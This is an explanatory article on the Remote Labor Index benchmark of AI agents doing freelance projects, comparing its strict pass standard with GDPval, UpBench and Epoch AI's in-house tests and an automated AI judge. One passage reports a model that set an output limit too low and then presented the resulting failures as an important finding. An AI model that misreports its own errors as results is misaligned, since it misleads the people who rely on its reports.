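The evaluation viewer's code is open-source. Outsiders can also run an agent on the 10 public projects, open its files next to the professional's and apply the three ratings. This is a good way to learn how demanding the standard is, but 10 projects are too few to confirm the published scores. If those projects are typical, an agent that passes 2.5% of projects would have about a 78% chance of passing none of them.

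Anyone checking the scores would need the private projects, the AI deliverables and the evaluators' individual verdicts. Developers who want a model evaluated need to contact Scale AI. The company acknowledges that manual evaluation is slow and expensive, which makes it hard to test new agents often. It reports automation rates to two decimal places on its leaderboard but notes there that they have no confidence interval.

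Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed RLI, GDPval and a third benchmark for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They find it intuitive to compare AI work directly with human work, but complain that little is known about how evaluators do it, particularly what helps an expert think like a paying customer and look beyond superficial features. They write that the RLI methodology contains only one sentence on the subject, an instruction to adopt a reasonable client's perspective.

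Their complaint is a little unfair, since the paper's appendix also describes the training and gives the exact wording of the ratings. But it is partly reasonable, because the appendix only summarizes the training materials. A video that walks through several borderline cases would teach evaluators much more about the client's perspective than one that only defines it, and we can't tell from the summary which kind they watched.

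Brand and Burnham also point out that the original papers list three judges for RLI and at least two for GDPval, but nobody has stated how many judged the models tested later. It is also unclear whether the audits covered those models in the same way. In 2025 there were so few passes that the researchers could re-examine every one, but the 15.8% pass rate that the Center for AI Safety reported for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 means about 38 passes for a single agent.

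Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its page and doesn't explain the label there or in the general FAQ for its benchmark collection. In the FAQ, it says that it has less detailed insight into benchmarks run by other organizations and relies on their creators to verify the scores. RLI is one of these benchmarks, and Epoch AI takes its results from the leaderboards of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The label most likely means that Epoch AI lacks the information to assess the benchmark's quality, not that it has found a problem. The label may also be out of date, since the page still describes the scores as being in the low single digits.

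## Why almost every deliverable failed in October 2025

Each of the six agents passed between two and six of the 240 projects. Many of the failed deliverables had obvious faults, such as missing files or childish drawings, so a somewhat more lenient standard would probably have produced low scores too. The main reason is probably that most projects involved images, video, 3D models or sound, which the agents handled badly and could hardly check. The pass-or-fail rule and the software the agents worked with probably mattered less.

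### The six scores

The first two columns of figures show how much of each agent's work passed, and the next two show what the professionals charged for the same projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | Total human price | Average per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | $287 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | $172 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | $256 |
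| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | $105 |

With so few passes, luck could account for much of the ranking. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying pass rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The simplest method adds and subtracts the same margin, but with two passes out of 240 it would put the lower limit below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* projects, and *z* is 1.96, the limits are:

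(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The calculation gives a range of 1.2% to 5.3% for Manus and 0.2% to 3.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It treats the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work and doesn't allow for evaluators' mistakes.

The two intervals overlap, so even the gap between first and last place could be chance. Comparing the two agents project by project doesn't help much. In the clearest possible win for Manus, its six passes would include both of Gemini's, leaving four projects that only Manus passed. If the agents were equally good, all four would still go to the same agent one time in eight. But even at the top of its interval, Manus would fail about 95% of such projects.

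The prices of the projects that agents passed are weak evidence that agents could manage only small jobs. Manus's six passes averaged about $287, well below RLI's average price of $632.60, and every other agent's passes also averaged well below it. But a few very expensive projects pull RLI's average up, so six projects picked at random would usually have a lower average too. Manus's average is also above RLI's median price of $200.

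A single project can greatly change an agent's total earnings. The Washington Post (2026) described a web game that a person had made for $1,485 and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted for less than $30. Claude's attempt must have failed, because the agent earned only $1,280 across all its projects. A success would have more than doubled its total. The $1,810 figure in Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home* doesn't match any agent's total in the paper.

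### The reasons evaluators gave

Mazeika and colleagues reviewed the written justifications from roughly 400 evaluations, about a tenth of the total, and sorted the faults into four categories. A deliverable could fall into more than one.

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete or malformed | 35.7% | 8 seconds of video instead of 8 minutes, missing source files |
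| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files, unusable formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes between 3D views |

The shares add up to 113.7%. Since the researchers put every deliverable into at least one category, at most 13.7% of deliverables were in more than one. That is surprisingly few, because Scale AI wrote in its announcement that a failed project "often" had several of these problems at once.

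The evaluators probably didn't record every problem. Their instructions were to stop once they found a critical flaw, and they couldn't judge an animation if its file wouldn't open. The percentages are therefore closer to the main reasons for rejection than to a full count of faults, and poor quality was probably more common than the reported 45.6%.

The figures give a rough idea of how much work would have failed a more lenient test. The shares for incomplete work and corrupted files add up to 53.3%. Allowing for overlap, between 40% and 53% of the deliverables had at least one of these faults. Some omissions may have been forgivable, such as a missing source file for an image the client only wanted to post online, but a client can't use an empty file or a video one-sixtieth of the requested length.

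The remaining deliverables failed only because they were poor or inconsistent, so a more generous evaluator might have passed some of them. The paper doesn't include grades for how bad each one was, but the researchers write that the errors were often glaring, which suggests that few came close to passing.

The Washington Post's examples vary in seriousness. One client wanted a digital version of a hand-drawn floor plan. The best AI version looked plausible but was less detailed than the professional's, and its layout was completely wrong. A builder who relied on it would be worse off than one with no plan, so it clearly fails by almost any standard.

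The dashboard about happiness in different countries is a less clear-cut case. The AI versions looked adequate at first, but some countries had no data, some text overlapped, and legends had the wrong colors or none. A client might have accepted one of these faults, but probably not all of them in a product meant for the public.

The web game was playable, which the newspaper called an impressive feat, and it might have pleased someone who wanted any working game. But the client had asked for a brewing theme, and the agent ignored that instruction.

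No agent produced acceptable work for the earbud advertisements. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made poor 3D models. The Manus deliverable was incomplete because it had no 3D model, and inconsistent because the earbuds changed appearance from one clip to the next. A company could hardly use it to advertise a real product.

### The work that passed

The successes were mostly small creative jobs with sound or images. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. They also successfully made logos and advertisements, wrote reports, collected data from websites and coded interactive charts.

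In its announcement, Scale AI concluded that agents were good at creating things from scratch but failed at complex editing and at following a precise brief with many steps. That conclusion fits the logos and the sound effects, but not all of the audio work. Separating a voice from its accompaniment and joining recordings are editing jobs that require working with the client's own files.

Perhaps a better explanation is that a single tool could produce most of the deliverable. Image generators can produce a finished logo, and ordinary audio software can join three recordings with a few typed commands. For a chart on a web page, the agent mainly has to write code, which these models were already good at. An architectural project, however, requires several kinds of work, and the results have to fit together.

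Bing Liu, Scale AI's director of research and one of the study's senior authors, gave a similar account in Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025). He said that agents did well at writing reports, solving software problems and combining data, but struggled with complex use of tools, ambiguous briefs and long tasks. The difficulty with tools fits the results well. Ambiguity explains the scores less convincingly, because the researchers kept only projects with complete briefs. Even so, words such as "engaging" still leave a lot to the agent's judgment.

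### The all-or-nothing rule

Because the automation rate gives no partial credit, an agent that does most things right can still get a very low score. Suppose, for illustration, that every project has ten independent parts and an agent gets each part right 70% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is:

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

That is close to Manus's actual score, yet an evaluator who gave credit for each part would award this imaginary agent 70%.

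Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work show a similar contrast. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave partial credit under a rubric, and the two leading models scored 65% on average. The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The calculation can't show that the same thing happened in RLI, because the ten parts and the 70% are invented. An agent with a 48% chance of getting each of five parts right would succeed on 2.5% of projects, and it would get most of its work wrong.

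The parts of a real project also aren't independent, as with the earbud model and its clips. When faults cluster in some projects, more of the others come out entirely right, so an agent that got 70% of all parts right would normally pass more than 2.8% of projects. The parts also differ in importance, and evaluators accepted some minor flaws.

With these made-up numbers, near misses would be much more common than passes. The agent would get exactly nine of the ten parts right on about 29 of the 240 projects (12%) and pass on about seven.

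Mazeika and colleagues don't report how many deliverables narrowly failed, but the reasons evaluators gave suggest that most were far from acceptable. Each agent may well have failed a few projects only because of the all-or-nothing rule. Counting those as successes could double or triple a score as low as Manus's, but Manus would still have failed more than nine projects in ten.

### The choice of work

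The scores also depend on which kinds of freelance work the researchers included. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects, which therefore "would not provide much information". They also excluded business writing and marketing copy. The final projects include none from Upwork's fourth writing category, editing and proofreading. Some projects in other categories do involve writing, such as market research reports.

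The researchers also left out a good deal of work that may be difficult for AI, such as customer service, recruiting and coaching, which require contact with people, and project management, which usually requires working with a team. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* mentions only exclusions of this kind and concludes that the 2.5% is "for the easy stuff". That is misleading because it ignores the writing the researchers left out as too easy.

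The Remote Labor Index excluded some work for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Most legal work contains personal information, and evaluators couldn't run mobile or desktop applications in the web-based viewer. Programming was one of the things AI did best, so leaving out these applications may also have lowered the scores.

The study excluded both work that is easy for AI and work that is hard for it, but the effects don't necessarily cancel out. If the researchers had added 30 writing projects and Manus had passed half of them, its score would have risen from 2.5% to 7.8% (21 out of 270). If they had instead added 30 projects with client contact and Manus had failed them all, its score would have fallen only to 2.2%. A score near zero can't fall much, so leaving out easy work affects it more than leaving out hard work. The automation rate would probably have been somewhat higher for a sample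 that included all of these kinds of work.

Within the categories they kept, the researchers didn't exclude any project on the grounds that current models could do it, so the low scores don't come from selecting individual projects that AI had already failed.

Brand and Burnham point out that the selection also skewed the benchmark towards multimedia work, because evaluators had to be able to judge each deliverable by looking at it or listening to it. They note that AI models in general were weaker with images and sound than with text. The same agents would probably have passed more projects in a benchmark made up mostly of reports and spreadsheets. But floor plans and product videos are a real part of the freelance market, and clients would have had good reason to refuse most of the ones the agents made.

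### Checking images and sound

Mazeika and colleagues say many deliverables failed because the agents could not check their work and correct mistakes, especially in architecture, game development and web development. An architect who draws a door in the wrong place can see the error and move it. An agent that draws by writing code can check that the code runs, but it needs a good understanding of the picture to recognize mistakes in the drawing. It can check a written report by rereading the text.

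Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who has studied AI systems, gave a related explanation in The Washington Post. A person making a picture of a product would use 3D software with a visual interface, but an AI model usually tries to produce the object by writing code, because that is closer to what its developers have trained it to do. Neubig added that it's harder to judge whether a design meets the client's request than whether code is correct.

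Jason Hausenloy, one of the RLI researchers, called many of the failures "kind of prosaic" in the same article. He blamed the models' poor visual understanding and their lack of long-term memory, which prevents them from learning from mistakes and feedback over days or weeks.

Poor visual understanding fits the evidence from October much better than poor memory does. It could explain the floor plan that didn't match the sketch and the misshapen earbuds, and it would also make such errors hard for the agents to notice. Poor memory can explain little of the result, because the agents had only one attempt at each project and no feedback to remember.

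Agents with access to a screen still failed almost every project. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could inspect screenshots of its files, passed five projects, as many as Grok 4 did from the command line. GPT-5 passed two projects with a desktop and four without one, a difference too small to show which setup was better.

Poor visual perception explains only some of the failures. An agent can detect an empty or corrupted file without judging its design, and it can measure a video's length with a single command. The Center for AI Safety observed in its July 2026 update that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output and rarely examine it critically. If the October agents had the same habit, some of their failures came from not checking their work at all.

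### The agent setup

Better software and more time might have prevented some failures. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents in the first tests had only an hour and little of the relevant software on their computers. The desktop agents used Linux, which doesn't run Photoshop or Fusion 360, a program for designing products in 3D. Those agents had to use alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD, which Brand and Burnham consider less capable.

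In the command-line setup, flaws in the supplied media generators' output also affected the agents' work. Brand and Burnham mention that Veo 3, the video generator, often got lettering wrong, which is a serious problem for an advertisement that has to show a company's name, even if the agent understood the brief. An agent could in principle add the text with other software, but that takes more steps and gives it more to check.

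These limits can't be the main reason for the low scores, because they didn't apply to every agent. Manus and ChatGPT agent used their developers' own tools, yet Manus passed only six projects and ChatGPT agent only three. Manus came first, so its setup may have helped a little, but a lead of one project over the next agent is very weak evidence.

The researchers later installed more software and set a much longer time limit. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model from Anthropic, then scored 3.75% on Scale AI's leaderboard, or nine projects out of 240, three more than Manus. Both the newer model and the better setup contributed to that increase, and the setup alone probably wouldn't have added many more passes in October.

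The evidence doesn't rule out a larger effect from a still better setup. The Center for AI Safety used far more generous setups in 2026, but it reported results from them only for newer models. A fair test would run one of the October models in both the old setup and a new one, and have evaluators judge both sets of deliverables the same way.

### Project length

Later results suggest that the length of the projects contributed little to the agents' failures. Brand and Burnham had given the long working times as one reason for the low scores, and Liu had listed long tasks among the agents' difficulties.

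For its July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional and calculated each model's pass rate in every group. Pass rates did not fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. The models still could not do some work that is fairly quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. They could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

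The Center's analysis relies on newer models, which passed enough projects to make such a comparison possible. The pattern could have been different in October 2025. Price and working time are closely related in RLI, with a correlation of 0.785 on logarithmic scales, and the projects the October agents passed were cheaper than average. Shorter projects may therefore have been easier for them, but there are too few passes to be confident.

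Working time is also a poor guide to how many things an agent has to get right. The apartment renovation required at least 23 items and the earbud project only seven, but Brand and Burnham report that the apartment took 22 hours and the earbuds 60. They think multimedia projects take so long because they involve many fiddly details. A professional may spend a whole day adjusting the movement in a short clip without adding to the number of files.

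Projects with more parts could have failed more often under the all-or-nothing rule, even though longer projects did not. Checking this would require pass rates grouped by the number of separate items each client ordered, but the researchers have published pass rates only by working time.

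## How similar work scores under other standards

GPT-5 passed 1.7% of the RLI projects in October 2025, but it scored about 20% on a benchmark of simple freelance jobs and 39% on one of professional office tasks. The pass standard explains some of this gap, but differences between the tasks explain more. Little of the agents' RLI work was close to acceptable, so changing the standard would have had a limited effect on their scores.

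### The Elo score

A pass rate near zero reveals little about which agents are better or whether they are improving. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculated Elo scores, a type of rating that comes from chess. For these, an evaluator opens two agents' deliverables for the same project, with the professional's version as a reference, and answers two questions:

- Which deliverable is closer to satisfying the brief, meaning closer to something a reasonable client would accept?
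- Which deliverable has the higher overall quality?

The evaluator can answer either question with a tie. The comparison is decided by the answer about the brief if at least one agent failed the project, and by the answer about quality if both succeeded. In October 2025 nearly every comparison involved at least one failure, so the scores mostly reflect how close the work came to being acceptable.

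In the earbud project, for example, Manus delivered no 3D model, while GPT-5 delivered a poor one. Neither result adds to the automation rate. In the Elo comparison, an evaluator decides which set of files the earbud company would have been closer to accepting, and the agent that produced it gets some credit even though its work failed.

Two evaluators judged each comparison, and a third joined if they disagreed. If all three gave different answers, the researchers recorded a tie, which counted as half a win for each agent. The researchers compared every pair of agents on at least 10 projects, with a median of 25, and also included the pass-or-fail results from comparing agents with the professionals.

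They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single score *R*. The chance that evaluators prefer competitor A to competitor B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The researchers set the professionals' score at 1,000, which leaves room for agents to overtake them. Manus was 491 points behind, which implies a 5.6% chance of winning against a professional:

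| Agent | Elo score | Implied chance against a professional |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 509 | 5.6% |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 436 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 3.3% |

These chances are all higher than the agents' pass rates, which is odd. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, and since a tie counts as only half a win, its measured result against the professionals was 2.5% at most. A single score per agent can't reproduce every result exactly, but a standard maximum-likelihood fit would at least match the agents' average result against the professionals. The researchers may have used smoothing that pulls extreme scores together, though they don't mention any. The automation rate is therefore the better guide to how often an agent matches a professional, and the Elo score is more useful for comparing agents with each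 other.

Evaluators found these comparisons harder than pass-or-fail verdicts. Each comparison took 17.4 minutes on average, and two evaluators gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked among the three answers at random. They preferred different agents in 5.9% of cases, compared with about 22% for random answers. In the remaining 37%, one evaluator had a preference and the other saw a tie. Most disagreements were therefore about whether the difference between deliverables was large enough to count, rather than which one was better.

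The Elo score also uses the failed projects, so it can detect differences that the pass rate misses. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro means that evaluators would prefer its work about 64% of the time. Their pass counts, six and two, are too small to show such a difference reliably. The Elo score is based on more evidence, since each agent took part in roughly 150 comparisons with the others. Even so, ChatGPT agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are within 18 points of one another, too close to rank with any confidence.

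Mazeika and colleagues also saw steady progress in the Elo scores, because newer models generally did better than older ones. The October scores support this only weakly, because the newest of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), came fourth, while Manus came first with work done mostly in June.

### OpenAI's GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study published in the same month, reported much higher scores. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat professionals in 47.6% of comparisons.

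GDPval covers the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP. It includes about five occupations from each sector, 44 in all, chosen because they are mostly digital and account for a large share of the sector's pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. The full collection has 1,320 tasks, and experts graded the models on 220 of them, five per occupation.

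Each GDPval task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's own finished work. One contributor, a retail executive, mentioned revenue forecasts and presentations, and an industrial engineer mentioned redesigning a layout to shorten walking distances. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering work such as writing, web search and administration. That description is a little narrow, because some tasks involve video, audio or engineering drawings.

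The tasks are still smaller than RLI's. The median task takes a professional 5 hours, compared with 11.5 for RLI, and most tasks produce a single file. The median value is $175, close to RLI's median price of $200, but Patwardhan and colleagues calculated it from working time and typical wages, not from prices paid.

The judges were experts in the occupation each task came from. They read the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more deliverables without being told who had made them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, whereas an RLI verdict took 11.4 minutes. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

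The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed the models' names from the file names but left the content unchanged, so experts could sometimes guess the origin from the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, well below RLI's 94.4%, but RLI's figure is high partly because nearly all the AI work failed.

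Claude Opus 4.1 came close to the professionals on GDPval, though not quite as close as its headline score of 47.6% suggests. That score counts ties in the model's favor. A model exactly as good as the professionals would win half the time if there were no ties, so with ties counted this way it would score somewhat above 50%.

### The effect of the standard and the effect of the tasks

GPT-5 took both tests. It passed 1.7% of the RLI projects and had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval. (The appendix that gives this figure defines it as wins only, while the headline results include ties, so it's unclear whether ties are part of it.)

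The two standards differ less than these scores do, since both compare the AI's work with a professional's. For a model to win or tie in GDPval, an expert must rank its work at least as high as the professional's. GDPval is arguably stricter about polish, because an expert can rank a deliverable lower for looking slightly worse, whereas RLI fails it only if its quality is significantly lower. The wording of the standards can't explain why GPT-5 scored more than 20 times as high on GDPval.

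GPT-5's setup also differed between the tests, but this probably had a modest effect. In one GDPval experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly before submitting them. The share of runs in which it viewed its work as images rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, a worthwhile gain but small next to the 37-point gap.

Most of the gap therefore seems to come from differences between the tasks. A GDPval task typically asks for one document, spreadsheet or presentation, while RLI consists largely of animation, 3D models, graphic design and sound. Within GDPval, models also did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

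The GDPval study also shows how much the standard can matter when the tasks stay the same. The researchers took a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad its work was. The experts rated the work "bad" or "catastrophic" about 29% of the time, and "acceptable but subpar" about 48% of the time, meaning it was usable but worse than the professional's. In the other 23% of ratings, they contradicted the original verdict and judged GPT-5's work better than the professional's.

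If that sample represents all of GPT-5's losses, and the 39.0% includes ties, one can estimate how much of its work was usable:

39% + 61% × (48% + 23%) ≈ 82%

This estimate is probably too high, because nobody rechecked GPT-5's wins, and some of those would presumably have turned into losses. But it suggests that GPT-5's GDPval score would roughly double if the work only had to be usable, rather than as good as a professional's.

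Relaxing the standard in the same way would have added far fewer passes in RLI than in GDPval, because RLI had much less work just below the threshold. Between 40% and 53% of the October deliverables were incomplete or had corrupted files, and many of the others had glaring faults.

### Upwork's UpBench

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison because it comes from Upwork, whose freelancers supplied most RLI projects. It tested three models on 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for on the platform. The researchers deliberately chose simple, well-defined jobs with a fixed price. The eight categories include engineering, software, writing and translation, but not design and creative work, which makes up a large part of RLI.

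UpBench uses the kind of rubric that the RLI researchers abandoned because it let unprofessional work through. An experienced freelancer divides each job into 5 to 20 criteria and labels each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An expert then marks every criterion as passed or failed and explains why. A job counts as completed only if it passes all the critical and important criteria, so the completion rate gives no partial credit either.

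Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. In RLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 0.8% and GPT-5 1.7%. The simpler jobs and the lack of design work probably account for much of the difference. The rubric may also have helped the agents see what to do, because the published procedure gives it to them with the job. An RLI agent sees only the brief and has to work out what matters to the client.

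UpBench's experts didn't look at the original freelancers' work or judge separately whether a client would accept the result. The results therefore can't show how much the rubrics themselves raised the scores, or how often work passes every important criterion and still looks amateurish.

On UpBench's 43 writing jobs, GPT-5 completed only 14% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4%, both below their averages, although Claude Sonnet 4 completed 51%. Clients on Upwork often set exact requirements, such as a number of advantages and disadvantages with a character limit for each, and well-written text can easily break one of them. The RLI researchers left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects, but adding it might not have raised every agent's score as much as that reasoning suggests.

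UpBench also let agents revise failed work using the expert's comments. On these simple jobs, one round of comments raised completion rates by 11 to 14 percentage points, to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.5% for GPT-5. RLI's agents got no comments from a client. This lowered their scores, but in October 2025 the effect was probably smaller than these gains, because feedback is less likely to fix an animation that is almost entirely missing.

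GPT-5's results under the different standards were:

| Test | What the work had to do | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| RLI | Match a professional and satisfy a reasonable client | 1.7% |
| UpBench, first attempt | Pass every critical and important criterion | 19.6% |
| UpBench, after one round of comments | The same | 33.5% |
| GDPval | Win a comparison with a professional's work | 39.0% |
| GDPval, with losses rated again | Be usable | About 82% |

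A rubric is particularly useful for showing what to improve. Yi and colleagues grouped similar criteria and compared each group's share of all criteria with its share of the failed ones. Requirements about the structure and data of financial reports made up 3.4% of all criteria but 7.5% of the failures, so agents failed them more than twice as often as average. An RLI evaluator's written reasons can also identify problems, but these are harder to count, and the evaluator may stop after the first serious problem.

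### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI's 2026 tests allow a more direct comparison because researchers judged the same work in two ways. Hong and colleagues reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but that every one of these outputs would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Work that scores 65% with partial credit would therefore score close to zero if it had to be ready to use.

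Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the test, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

Models tended to pass the easier items and fail those that required judgment, so the average of 65% doesn't mean that a person would have to do only the remaining 35% of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher would have to notice the mistake, repeat the experiment and rewrite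 the conclusions, even if the rest of the report was fine.

The test has only 11 tasks, so even a model that failed all of them could have a true success rate as high as about 24% on similar work, by the same method that gave the 5.8% bound for RLI's wrong failures. The choice of tasks also made the models look somewhat worse. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Including it would have given a fuller picture of the staff's work.

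In November, Hong tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard for an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on RLI, so a model can pass two in five freelance projects and still not be good enough to work unsupervised at a particular organization. The difference may be due to the tasks as much as the standard, since designing a good experiment requires different skills from making an advertisement.

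One advantage of Epoch AI's method is that the judges know exactly what they need. RLI evaluators have to imagine a client, whereas an Epoch AI researcher can decide whether to publish the chart. But the result depends on the organization's habits. Claude Fable 5.1 lost marks for a cluttered graphic that didn't follow Epoch AI's plain style, which another employer might have minded less.

The method is most useful to an employer who wants to know which parts of a job to hand over to AI. In an earlier article, *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own work, and the AI agents failed all of his tasks. The article recommends the same method for tracking how AI might affect people's jobs: choose tasks they really do, see how well AI does them, and repeat the test regularly.

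### Whether the RLI standard is too strict

One objection to the RLI standard is that it gives no credit for useful but unfinished work. If a professional can repair an agent's draft in an hour, the draft could save most of the 11.5 hours that the median RLI project takes. The draft would still count as a failure in the automation rate, just as an empty file would.

The saving depends on how long it takes to check the draft, and GDPval provides figures for this. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the time the expert would need alone, the expected time is:

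*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

For GPT-5 the averages were about 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 minutes for the review and 404 minutes for an expert working alone:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This saves the expert only about 11% of the time, even though GPT-5 wins 39% of the comparisons. A model has to win about 28% of them to make up for the time spent reviewing. GPT-4o, an older model with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down.

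Patwardhan and colleagues call this approach "fix it yourself", but the formula assumes that the expert starts from scratch whenever the model's work isn't good enough. In practice, the expert could often keep part of it. If an inadequate draft still cut the remaining work in half, for example, the expected time would fall to about 237 minutes, a saving of 41%. People who say RLI undervalues drafts have a good point, because much of the benefit of AI may come from work that fails the test.

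The argument for RLI's standard is that it measures whether an AI can replace the freelancer, and an AI hasn't done that if the client still has to finish the job. The tree-care company orders an animation because nobody there can make one, so if the draft is incomplete, the owner still has to find an animator, explain the project, and pay for the remaining work.

Scale AI also distinguishes skill at isolated tasks from the reliability needed to complete a whole job. It goes further by saying the results don't support fears of imminent, widespread automation. The low pass rate was good evidence that agents couldn't yet take over complete projects. It was weaker evidence about employment because, as The Washington Post pointed out, companies may decide they need fewer employees if each one gets more done with AI. That could happen even if no agent ever passed an RLI project.

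Excluding drafts from the automation rate is right, as long as nobody takes the rate for a measure of usefulness. The rate measures how often AI could serve a client who wants finished work and has no specialist to check or repair it.

A harder objection to answer is that RLI never tested how often a second freelancer would pass, so nobody knows what score would count as human level. The professionals' success rate is 100% by design, because the researchers kept only projects in which the human work fulfilled the brief. On a real marketplace, some freelancers misunderstand the client, miss the deadline or deliver poor work. The benchmark excluded those jobs but counts all of the agents' misunderstandings against them.

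The freelancers also chose which work to sell. They sold about 1.5 projects each, out of an average of 89 jobs on Upwork, and may well have picked their best. They may also have chosen a project for other reasons, such as a brief that was easy to find or a client who wouldn't object. The small payment gave them little reason to search for long, though few people would pick a job that went badly.

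As a rough illustration, suppose a second freelancer is exactly as good as the first, and one of their two versions of each project is always at least slightly better. The second freelancer's work would then be worse on half of the projects. If evaluators required work at least as good as the first freelancer's, the second would score about 50%, or less if the first had submitted unusually good work, but the score could be close to 100% if evaluators passed everything a reasonable client would accept.

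The reply about replacing the worker doesn't settle this, because a client who replaces one freelancer with another doesn't require the new one to match the old one's best work. The pass rate of ordinary freelancers hardly mattered in October 2025, because 2.5% is far below any plausible human score. It matters much more for an agent that scores 41.3%. That agent is less than half as successful as ordinary freelancers if they would pass 95% of the projects, but already close to their level if they would pass only 50%.

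## Whether an AI could do the judging

An AI can rank agents roughly correctly by the quality of their RLI work, but it passes far too much of the better-looking work to replace human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety found this in July 2026 when it tested an automated judge, an AI agent that does the evaluator's job. A reliable automated judge would be valuable because manual evaluation is slow and expensive, and it takes longer as the work improves.

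### Judging as a job for an agent

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues relied on people to judge the work because they considered evaluation itself a demanding task, involving complex computer use and sometimes learning on the job. The evaluator has to find the important files in a folder, open each one in suitable software and examine it as its format requires, which can mean playing a web game, listening to a piece of music or turning a 3D model around.

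AI agents at the time could hardly check the images and sound they produced, and a judge built on the same models would have had the same weakness.

Still, judging work is usually easier than doing it. Someone who can't animate can recognize a clumsy animation, and a short script can detect an empty file or an eight-second video. An automated judge might have caught the crudest failures of 2025, but flaws that show only on close inspection are harder to catch.

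### The July 2026 experiment

The Center for AI Safety built its judge from an unnamed leading AI model. The judge opened the AI's and the professional's deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the AI's work.

The researchers then set a single threshold for how favorable the judge's assessment had to be for work to pass. They tuned it on work by four earlier models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max) until the judge passed about the same share of that work as people had, 3.3%. If each model attempted all 240 projects, that is about 32 passes out of 960.

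With the threshold fixed, they applied the judge to two newer models it had not seen:

| Work judged | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used for tuning | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | About 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | About 2.3× |

The result didn't depend on the exact cutoff. Other reasonable settings inflated the two new scores by similar factors.

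The researchers chose the threshold to make the judge's pass rate closely match the human pass rate on the earlier models, so the match is not evidence that the judge was accurate. The match is also only in the total number of passes, and a judge that picked 32 of the 960 deliverables at random would have matched it just as well. The Center doesn't report how often the judge and the evaluators agreed about individual projects.

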